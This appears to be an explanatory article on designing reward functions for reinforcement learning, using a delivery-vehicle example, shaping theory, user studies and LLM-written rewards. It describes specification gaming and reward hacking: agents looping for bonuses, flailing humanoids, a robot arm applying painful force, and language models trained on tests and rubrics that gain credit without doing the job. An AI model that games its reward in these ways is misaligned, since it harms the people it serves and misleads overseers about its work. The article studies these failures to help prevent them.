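# Writing a reward function by hand or learning it from selected human answers: where errors arise and how to choose the questions

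## What a reward function does and the two ways to obtain one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The situation then changes and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, to cool data centres and to train language models.

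With this method, the designer need not know how to solve the problem and only has to be able to rate solutions, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This is why an agent can become better at a job than the people who trained it. But the rating is the agent's only description of the job, so if the rating is wrong, the agent becomes good at something the designer did not want.

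### Policies, trajectories and returns

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For each state (the situation the agent is in) it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. One run of behaviour is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward function is a formula that gives each step of the trajectory a number, and the return is the sum of those numbers:

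G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Below 1, later rewards count for less, which keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Roy's rule of thumb is that the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 means roughly 100 steps. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and its effect depends on how long a step lasts. If a reward of 10 arrives after half an hour and γ = 0.99, it still counts for about 7.4 when each step lasts a minute. When each step lasts a second, it counts for less than a millionth of a point, and the agent has almost no reason to pursue it.

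The same policy can produce different trajectories because the world is partly random. A policy's score is therefore its expected return, the average of G over the trajectories it produces, each weighted by its probability. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that this score ranks all possible policies. The ranking exists before any learning starts, and a learning algorithm only searches for a highly ranked policy.

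### A delivery vehicle with two routes

Suppose a vehicle has to deliver a parcel. The people it serves value a delivery at 10 points, each collision at -1000 and each minute on the road at -0.1. Staying parked scores 0. The fast route takes 20 minutes, and the vehicle crashes on 1% of trips. The cautious route takes 30 minutes, and the vehicle crashes on 0.1% of trips. A crash happens halfway through the trip and prevents the delivery. There is no discounting.

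A completed fast trip is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and a completed cautious trip 10 − 3 = 7. A crash on the fast route comes after 10 minutes and scores −1001; on the cautious route it comes after 15 minutes and scores −1001.5. The expected values of the two policies are then:

- fast: 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−1001) = −2.09
- cautious: 0.999 × 7 + 0.001 × (−1001.5) = 5.99

So the cautious route is best, followed by staying parked and then the fast route. Yet a completed trip on the fast route is the best single trip anyone could watch.

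### When a reward agrees with what people want

The points in this example are the true utility, which is how good a trajectory is according to the people the agent serves, even if no one has written it down. The example stipulates this utility, but a real designer has no formula for it and uses a reward function as a stand-in. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort among the things that matter. The people with a stake include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents, and the weight their interests deserve can differ by region.

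A reward function can stand in for the true utility if it produces the same ranking, even if its numbers differ. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it orders outcomes, and also probability distributions over outcomes, as the human stakeholder does. A reward function can order outcomes correctly and still misorder distributions. In Knox's example, a successful drive gets 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the correct order. But a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked, and the stakeholder in the example disagrees. The same problem arises with the delivery vehicle, where a collision penalty far below 1000 doesn't change the order of individual trips but moves the fast route from last place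 to first.

Agreement can also be partial. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures it by checking whether the reward, together with its discount factor, ranks pairs the same way a person did. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total, so it runs from −1 to 1. The score depends on which pairs are included, so a high score doesn't rule out errors on other pairs. Knox's reward scores a perfect 1 on the three plain outcomes, but adding the gamble makes six pairs, one of them in the wrong order, and lowers the score to 4/6, or 0.67.

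Many different reward functions are equally good because only the ranking of trajectories matters. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ranking, and so does adding a constant to the return of every trajectory. Knox warns that adding a constant to every *step* can change the ranking, because trajectories can differ in length. For example, if the delivery vehicle receives an extra 0.2 per minute on the road, the time penalty of 0.1 becomes a bonus of 0.1. Ignoring collisions, a vehicle that circles the block all day then scores higher than one that delivers.

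All of this assumes that a reward function can express what people want in the first place. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that it can, for anything we would call a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions. They start from a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires preferences over gambles to meet four conditions:

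- *Completeness:* for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not flip it.
- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A utility function whose expected value reproduces the preferences exists if and only if these conditions hold, and it is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

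A reward that scores one step at a time needs a fifth condition. Adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, the discount, but must not change it in any other way. A customer who forgives one delay but not a second violates this condition, unless the state records the first delay. Philosophers are more likely to attack completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single number rules out goals that people find impossible to compare. This objection seems right in principle and is a reason to be careful with values like justice and mercy, but it matters less for quantities like parcels and minutes.

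### Weights times features

The delivery utility has a simple form that much of the work on reward design relies on. It takes a few measurable features of a trip, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = 10 × deliveries − 1000 × collisions − 0.1 × minutes

One convenience of this linear form is that the value of a policy depends only on its average features:

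| Policy | Deliveries per trip | Collisions per trip | Minutes per trip | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 0.99 | 0.01 | 19.9 | −2.09 |
| Cautious route | 0.999 | 0.001 | 29.985 | 5.99 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear reward function can still capture nonlinear effects. If the second half-hour of delay hurts more than the first, the designer can add "minutes beyond 30" as another feature and keep the sum. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend the linear form partly for this flexibility and partly because people can read it. They also note that only the direction of the list of weights matters, not its length, so weights of 100, −10,000 and −1 would describe the same preferences as 10, −1000 and −0.1. The three weights therefore amount to two exchange rates: a collision is as bad as 100 deliveries are good, and a delivery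 is worth 100 minutes. Someone who can't put a number on a collision may still have a view on these rates.

### Writing the formula or asking people

One way to obtain a reward function is to write it by hand. The designer decides what matters, finds something measurable for each item, and sets the weights. In Shi and Knox's driving example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be about saving time, which is measured by the trip's duration in seconds.

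For some tasks, it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and most people can recognize a well-scrambled egg but don't know how to describe one in terms of those readings.

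The other way is to ask people about behaviour and fit a reward function to their answers, which is called a reward model. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers by giving each step a reward, while the agent trained on those predicted rewards and supplied new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward. An algorithm can also infer the reward from demonstrations, but then somebody has to be able to perform the task.

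Developers of language models adopted the same idea. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and annotators (the people who answer the questions) say which of two responses they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common design in which the reward is again weights times features, but the features are numbers from inside the language model, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Nobody chose these features one by one, and their weights can't be read as a trade-off like the one between collisions and minutes.

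Shi and Knox's method combines the two ways. People list candidate features based on the task's objectives and state which features causally affect which others. An algorithm then picks the cheapest set of features that accounts for the ones that matter, and people's answers to comparisons determine the weights.

### From answers to numbers

An answer such as "A is better than B" contains no number, so learning a reward from answers needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A depends only on how much more utility A has:

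P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If a completed fast trip is worth 8 and a completed cautious trip is worth 7, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 answers should favour the fast trip. The difference between the completed cautious trip and a parked vehicle is 7, so 99.9% of answers should favour the cautious trip. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also found that people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious, and assumed that 10% of answers are random.

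The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so people's answers give no information about a constant added to both. This is harmless if the constant is the same for every trajectory. The scale of the utilities does matter, because it expresses how consistently people answer. If the two trips were worth 80 and 70, the model would predict that almost everyone would choose the trip worth 80.

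In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that how often a response wins is often a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. People nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and they also nearly always prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the win rates are equally lopsided, the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred language model if its only data is which response won on each prompt.

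Almost everyone prefers that the delivery vehicle complete its trip rather than crash, whether the penalty for a collision is 50 points or 1000. Comparisons of that kind do little to distinguish the two penalties, even though the choice of route depends on which one is used.

To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 comparisons. A model that learned from these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one that learned from choices alone. The test favours the model trained on amounts, and the annotators didn't actually pay. Still, the result is decent evidence that people can report strength of preference and that choices alone omit much of this information.

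Learning a reward still requires judgement, but about different things and often from different people. According to Muslimani and colleagues, writing a reward usually involves a domain expert, who knows what good behaviour is but not how to express it as a reward, and a practitioner, who can write the formula but depends on the expert for its content. Together they have to get the features, measurements and weights right. With a learned reward, nobody has to state the weights, but someone has to decide which behaviours to show and what to ask about them, and the annotators have to be able to answer. Anyone who must give an agent an objective therefore needs to know what has to be right under each approach and who can get it right.

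## Writing the reward by hand and where errors enter

The delivery vehicle example came with its terms and weights already chosen. A designer usually starts with a sentence or two about the task and has to turn them into a formula by choosing outcomes, measurements and weights. Many designers then add extra rewards to speed up learning. Next, they train an agent, watch what it does and revise the formula. A different error can enter at each step.

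### Listing the outcomes

Shi and Knox start by listing every objective anyone can think of, then ask why each one matters. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both lead to "minimize cost", and "drive smoothly" leads to the comfort of the passengers. The designer keeps asking until the remaining objectives matter for their own sake. This helps avoid rewarding a means instead of an end. For example, a vehicle rewarded for avoiding tolls will avoid them even when the detour costs more in fuel than the toll.

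The error at this step is a missing term. Anything the designer leaves out effectively has a weight of zero, so the agent will sacrifice it for the smallest gain in something that counts. Suppose a shortcut across a pedestrian square cuts the cautious trip from 30 minutes to 22, with the same risk of a crash. The formula adds 0.8 points for the time saved and subtracts nothing for the people who have to jump aside. The shortcut scores 6.79 against 5.99 for the cautious route, so training favours it, even if the residents would count each crossing as a loss of 5 points. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the missing term, so someone has to think of the square beforehand or see the vehicle drive across it.

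### Finding something to measure

An objective like "minimize passenger discomfort" needs a measurable stand-in, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable. They suggest a passenger satisfaction score for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) for collisions.

The danger here is a poor proxy, a measurement that doesn't reliably track what it stands for. Peak acceleration, for example, is a poor proxy for collisions because it is high when a vehicle brakes hard to avoid hitting a child and almost zero when a vehicle scrapes slowly along a row of parked cars. If the designer can count collisions directly, as in most simulators, that is clearly better.

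Shi and Knox offer remedies for three common problems. If no proxy exists, the designer splits the objective into more concrete parts. If the designer can't observe the proxy in the agent's training environment, they measure one of its causes instead. If an agent could game the proxy, the designer uses several that the agent can satisfy together only by behaving close to the way people want.

The drawback of measuring a cause of the desired outcome is that the function then rewards a means instead of the end. For example, keeping a long distance from the car ahead helps prevent collisions and is easy to measure, but a vehicle scored on its following distance can get full marks by driving around an empty industrial estate.

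### Counting the same thing twice

A long list of outcome variables usually contains overlaps. A slow trip makes the parcel late and burns more fuel, so "minutes", "lateness" and "fuel" partly measure the same delay. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.1 points per minute for time, which is the right total penalty for delay, and then adds two more terms that each subtract another 0.1 per minute for the same delay. Each penalty looks reasonable by itself, but together they reduce the cautious route's score to 9.99 − 1 − 0.3 × 29.985, which is just below zero. Staying parked scores exactly zero, so the best policy is never to leave the depot.

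Shi and Knox remove overlaps with a diagram of causes, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it affects. A variable is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. If minutes affect both lateness and fuel, and hard braking also affects fuel, then measuring only minutes covers lateness but not fuel. Measuring both minutes and hard braking covers all four variables. If each variable takes a given amount of effort to measure, finding the set that covers the important ones with the least total effort is the same problem as finding the least-effort way to cut every path through a network, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

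The method depends on someone drawing a correct diagram. It can also treat a feature as redundant when a reward made of weights times features still needs it. For example, the number of minutes determines whether a parcel is late, so a designer may drop "lateness" as redundant. But a fixed penalty per minute can't reproduce a deadline, where one particular minute matters far more than the others, so the designer may have to bring lateness back as a separate feature.

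### Setting the weights

A wrong weight can do as much harm as a missing term, though some weights can vary widely without changing which policy is best. With the other two weights unchanged, the cautious route is the best of the three original policies for any collision penalty between about 102 and about 6,990 points. Below that range the fast route is best, and above it staying parked is best. Among these three policies, a penalty of 500 or 3,000 therefore selects the same route as 1,000, while a penalty of 50 selects the fast route, which crashes on 1% of trips.

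Designers don't know where such limits lie when they choose the weights, so Shi and Knox infer the weights from people's answers. Their algorithm generates pairs of hypothetical trips, described by their features, and the person picks the one they would rather have. Each answer rules out all the weights that imply the opposite choice.

### Adding rewards to speed up learning

The delivery vehicle earns its 10 points only at the customer's door. An agent that starts by acting at random may never get there, so it may never learn that deliveries earn points. Designers often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for signs of progress that nobody wants for their own sake. In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this because the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils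 of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, point out that Sutton and Barto break this rule themselves by adding an exploration bonus to one of the book's algorithms.

In a classic example of a hand-written reward going wrong, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding it to a goal. A bonus for progress towards the goal led the agent to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly without arriving.

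The same problem can arise with the delivery vehicle. Suppose the customer lives 10 kilometres away, and the designer adds 1 point for every kilometre the vehicle gets closer but deducts nothing for moving away. Driving one kilometre away and back takes four minutes at 30 kilometres per hour. The vehicle loses 0.4 points for the time and gains 1 for the return, a net gain of 0.6. After 17 loops, a little over an hour, it has gained more than a delivery is worth, and it can keep looping for as long as the trip lasts.

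In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a theorem that shows how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses roughly how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the result in two parts. Adding F to any reward function leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Conversely, this is the only kind of shaping reward for which that holds in every environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the whole reward.

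The proof of the first part is short. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This telescoping leaves only the first and last potentials, however long the trajectory is. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as the trajectory gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This constant is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

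For the vehicle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the customer in kilometres. The vehicle now loses 1 point for driving a kilometre away and regains it by driving back. If it drives in a loop, it gains nothing from shaping and still loses 0.4 points for the time.

Tasks that end need one more condition. The delivery example has no discounting, so the final state's potential keeps its full weight, and it differs between a vehicle at the customer's door and one still at the depot. As Bahrpeyma explains, the usual solution is to set the potential to zero at every end state, however the trip ended. The table compares the results with and without this rule for a crash 5 kilometres from the customer.

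| Policy | True utility | Shaped, potential at the end = minus the distance left | Shaped, potential at the end = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious route | 5.99 | 15.99 | 15.99 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fast route | −2.09 | 7.86 | 7.91 |

With the rule, every policy gains exactly 10 points, so their ranking doesn't change. Without it, the fast, dangerous route moves above staying at the depot. Nobody will notice this error while the cautious route is open, because the vehicle will still take that route. If roadworks close it, the vehicle will take the dangerous route when it should stay at the depot.

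For the simplest kind of learning algorithm, which keeps a table of estimated values, Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding F has the same effect as starting with Φ(s) as the estimate for each state. A good potential therefore gives the agent a good first guess, but a bad one can slow learning, because the theorem on shaping covers only which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it. Shaping of this kind also cannot repair the original reward, so if the formula leaves out the pedestrian square, it will still be missing after F is added.

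### What happens when practitioners write rewards

Most designers work by trial and error rather than from theorems. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and change the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people with expertise in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function this way.

The researchers tested how well this works on a small task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

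A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither]

The true measure itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Because it is known, the researchers could check any other reward against it.

They first tested 5,196 reward functions by computer, training ten agents on each. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. If the same rewards work well under both settings, the two rankings should agree. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the discount factor changed, tau was 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5.

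Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because changing the discount factor changes the objective. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, is not part of the objective, yet two different learning rates gave an agreement of only 0.11. Evidently, a designer who finds that a reward works well in one set-up learns little about how it will do in another.

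Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. One of 107 rewards that people had written by hand, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], led to 232,055 non-hungry steps over a training run with an algorithm called DDQN, but to 107 such steps with another called A2C. For A2C and a third algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the true measure with no shaping.

The researchers then gave the task to 30 people from four American universities who had used reinforcement learning in research or taken an in-depth course on it. Most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten. They tried about four rewards each, and 97% added some shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone.

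The share of submitted rewards with the right best policy was 83% when food and water were in adjacent corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of these practitioners submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of a grid with 16 or 36 squares. They knew the layout could change, because the program drew a new one each time they trained an agent.

Booth and colleagues also checked whether people had overfitted their reward, tuning it to one algorithm at the expense of others. They could assess this for 22 people, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for example, dropped a reward that reached 138,092 non-hungry steps with DDQN and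 submitted one that reached 1,031.

This definition of overfitting is broad. Someone who tried four rewards counts as overfitting if any of the three they dropped does better on any of three algorithms. The 53% is more reliable because the researchers calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm.

### How a sensible-looking reward made endless drinking optimal

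Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Being free only of thirst is better than being free only of hunger, so the first gets 0.3 and the second gets −0.35. This ranking of the four situations is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which scores zero on the true measure.

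Adding up the rewards shows why. In the 4 × 4 grid with food and water nine steps apart, an agent that keeps drinking is always hungry and almost never thirsty. Even if it is thirsty on a tenth of the steps, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 points per step.

Now suppose the agent sets out for the food:

- On the way there it collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, if it doesn't become thirsty.
- At the food it eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, for roughly 9 points.
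- On the way back it is hungry and thirsty for nine steps, which costs 9 points.

Even in the lucky case, the total is less than 3 points for 28 steps, or about 0.1 per step. The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39%. On the other trips the agent has to turn back without eating, so drinking earns more per step.

P25 had judged each situation by itself, but the learning algorithm added the judgements up over time. 83% of the participants reasoned the same way, which Booth and colleagues consider the main cause of the invalid rewards. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, and even they didn't always avoid the mistake. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet P23's own reward gives 0.5 points for that state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

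The 0.3 is a shaping reward, since relieving thirst is not itself a goal of the task. The potential-based version would give every state without thirst a potential of 0.3. The agent would then gain about 0.3 once when it quenched its thirst and lose it again when thirst returned, so standing at the water would earn nothing over time.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice. The first definition states the problem, stays fixed, and is used to judge the result. The second is a training aid that the designer may adjust freely. This seems to be the study's most useful lesson. The study covered a single toy task, most participants were students, and they had only an hour. However, few real tasks are as simple, and few come with a known true measure to check against.

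### Having a language model write the reward

If people write rewards by trial and error, a language model can do the same with more patience. The best-known system is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Eureka*. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and then runs a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions as computer code.
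2. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A separate measure of success, which the researchers supply, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate together with a report on how each of its terms developed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka runs this loop five times. The report matters because a score alone doesn't show which reward term is causing a problem. If a term's value stays flat throughout training, for instance, the policy isn't responding to it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

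Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm ran with settings that suited their rewards. But Eureka had the advantage of up to 80 attempts per search.

But people supply the measure of success in step 3. In Booth and colleagues' terms, Eureka automates the training aid and takes the statement of the problem as given. This helps, since Booth and colleagues' participants made their mistakes in the training aid, but it doesn't fix a missing term or a poor proxy in the measure of success.

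Many variants of the loop have appeared since. Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic built a benchmark called BIRD to compare them, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). They tested 30 design choices, such as how much history the language model gets to see. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each candidate by the training snapshot that scored highest under that candidate's own reward
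- giving the language model its feedback in summarized form
- scoring candidates by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the language model the last four rounds of the exchange

Tips on reward engineering in the prompt had no clear benefit, and neither did the environment's source code.

The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written reward, called the reference reward. Over five rounds of revision, the distance mostly stayed the same or grew slightly, even though the policies improved. This fits the distinction between the two jobs of a reward, because the search was finding better training aids, which need not resemble the objective.

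Two of the researchers then watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. The worst results came from a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 policies, 9 reached more than 75% of the reference reward, but the robots flailed their way forward and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. In another simulation, a robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

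Only two people rated the clips, and both knew what the study was about. Their agreement on what counts as natural was moderate overall, and of the 75 clips they rated as largely completed, just 11 looked clearly unnatural. For the humanoid, however, 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible score for naturalness. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the trained policies. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what looks natural. The human-written reference reward leaves out most of what people mean by walking.

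Some systems have no measure of success and instead use another AI model to judge the policies from video frames. In BIRD, this judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but its average error almost doubled on the best ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge with errors that large can't distinguish a good policy from a very good one, and it becomes less accurate as the search finds better policies.

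So a language model is a good choice for writing the shaping terms and adjusting the weights if there is a trustworthy way to score the result, but a poor one for deciding what counts as success unless people check the resulting behaviour.

### Tests and rubrics for language models

Language models now learn in large part from rewards that people write by hand. For mathematics and programming, the reward is often a simple check. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the usual checks are an exact match with a known answer or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the expected output. A solution gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

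The designer still has to go through the same steps with such a check, even though it looks as objective as a reward can be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to verify an answer doesn't determine what to reward or by how much, because a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. A correct final answer can also come from flawed reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training on mathematics in which additional criteria penalize faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought of, so code can pass the tests without doing the job.

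Most questions have no answer key. For these, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, where each feature is 1 if the response meets its criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for a medical question might give 4 points for naming the likely cause, 4 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning side effects.

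Every error from the delivery example can occur here. If no criterion covers false statements, an answer that recommends a dangerous dose can still get all 10 points. If one criterion covers side effects in general and another covers nausea, one sentence about nausea may count twice. "Mentions when to see a doctor" is a proxy for useful advice, and an answer can satisfy it with a stock phrase.

A rubric can introduce errors because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than everything it should leave out. The model that applies the rubric may also give credit where none is due. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in medical and scientific tasks. A stronger judging model removed much of the undeserved credit. But even with strong judges, training on rubrics produced responses that were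 more complete but less accurate, and judges working without a rubric rated them worse overall.

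## What a small error in the reward costs

Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle leaves out a zero and writes the collision penalty as 100 instead of 1000. The rest of the reward function is correct. The three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected return with a penalty of 100 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 6.91 | −2.09 |
| Cautious route | 6.89 | 5.99 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

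The fast route scores 0.02 points higher, so a vehicle trained on this reward takes it. In 1,000 trips it will crash about ten times, compared with once on the cautious route. Regret is the true utility an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the best one. Here it is 5.99 − (−2.09) = 8.08 points per trip.

The training results give the designer little reason to suspect an error in the reward. The vehicle averages 6.91 points, which is more than any of the three policies would earn under the correct reward, and 99 out of 100 trips end in a quick delivery.

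### How the loss depends on the weight

With a penalty of c, the fast route has an expected return of 7.91 − 0.01c and the cautious route 6.99 − 0.001c. The two are equal when c is about 102, the lower limit mentioned earlier. The vehicle takes the fast route at a penalty of 101 and the cautious route at 103, and the true utilities of these behaviours differ by about 8 points.

The size of an error in a weight is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call a reward misspecified when the resulting behaviour fails to meet the user's expectations, however small the numerical error. If the user expects the cautious route, a value of 101 makes the reward misspecified, while 103 does not.

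The loss jumps because the vehicle has only three policies to choose from. If it could choose from a continuous range, the loss would grow gradually. Suppose the vehicle can take any number of minutes t over the trip and crashes with probability 0.09/t, and ignore the deliveries lost to crashes. The expected penalty for time and collisions is then 0.1t + 1000 × 0.09/t points, which is lowest at 30 minutes, when it is 6 points. If the designer sets the collision penalty to 900 instead of 1000, the vehicle takes 28.5 minutes and loses less than 0.01 points of true utility per trip. If the designer sets it to 100, the vehicle takes 9.5 minutes and loses 4.4 points.

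### When a small error is harmless

There is a general guarantee for small errors, but it needs the written reward to be nearly right at every step. Suppose the written reward never differs from the true one by more than e, whatever the state and whatever the action. Over a whole trajectory, with discount factor γ, the errors can add up to at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

So for any policy, the expected return under the written reward, W, is within e/(1 − γ) of the true expected return, V. Call the truly best policy B, and call the policy that is best under the written reward A. Then:

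- V(B) ≤ W(B) + e/(1 − γ), because the written reward can underrate B by only that much
- W(B) ≤ W(A), because A has the highest written return
- W(A) ≤ V(A) + e/(1 − γ), because the written reward can overrate A by only that much

Putting the three lines together gives

regret = V(B) − V(A) ≤ 2e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per step, regret is at most 2 points. Reducing the error to 0.001 lowers this bound to 0.2, as does lowering γ to 0.9 while keeping the error at 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for agents that look further ahead, because errors can accumulate over more steps.

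The loss can be that large in the worst case. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the true reward for one is 0.02 higher per step. If the written reward is 0.01 too low for the better action and 0.01 too high for the other, the two actions tie. An agent that always picks the worse one loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to a discounted loss of 2 points at γ = 0.99.

The delivery example has no discounting, but if every run lasts at most 30 one-minute steps, the same argument shows that regret is at most 2 × 30 × e. If the error on each step is at most 0.05 points, which is half the penalty for a minute on the road, regret is at most 3 points. Staying parked is 5.99 points worse than the cautious route, and the fast route is worse still, so the vehicle will choose the cautious route even with errors this large.

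### Why a dropped digit is not a small error

The dropped zero changes the reward only on the step where the vehicle crashes, but the error on that step is 900 points. With e = 900, the formula gives an upper bound on regret of 54,000 points, which is too loose to be useful to the designer.

A missing term has the same effect. In the example of the shortcut across the pedestrian square, the reward is correct on every step except the crossing, where it is 5 points too high. The vehicle takes the shortcut, which has a true utility of about 1.79, so the regret is 4.2 points.

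Such errors can be hard to see in an average. On the cautious route the vehicle crashes about once in 30,000 minutes, so the dropped zero causes an average error of only 0.03 points per minute. An error of that size on *every* step would be harmless, but with this one the vehicle loses 8.08 points per trip. So a low average error doesn't guarantee that a learned reward is harmless.

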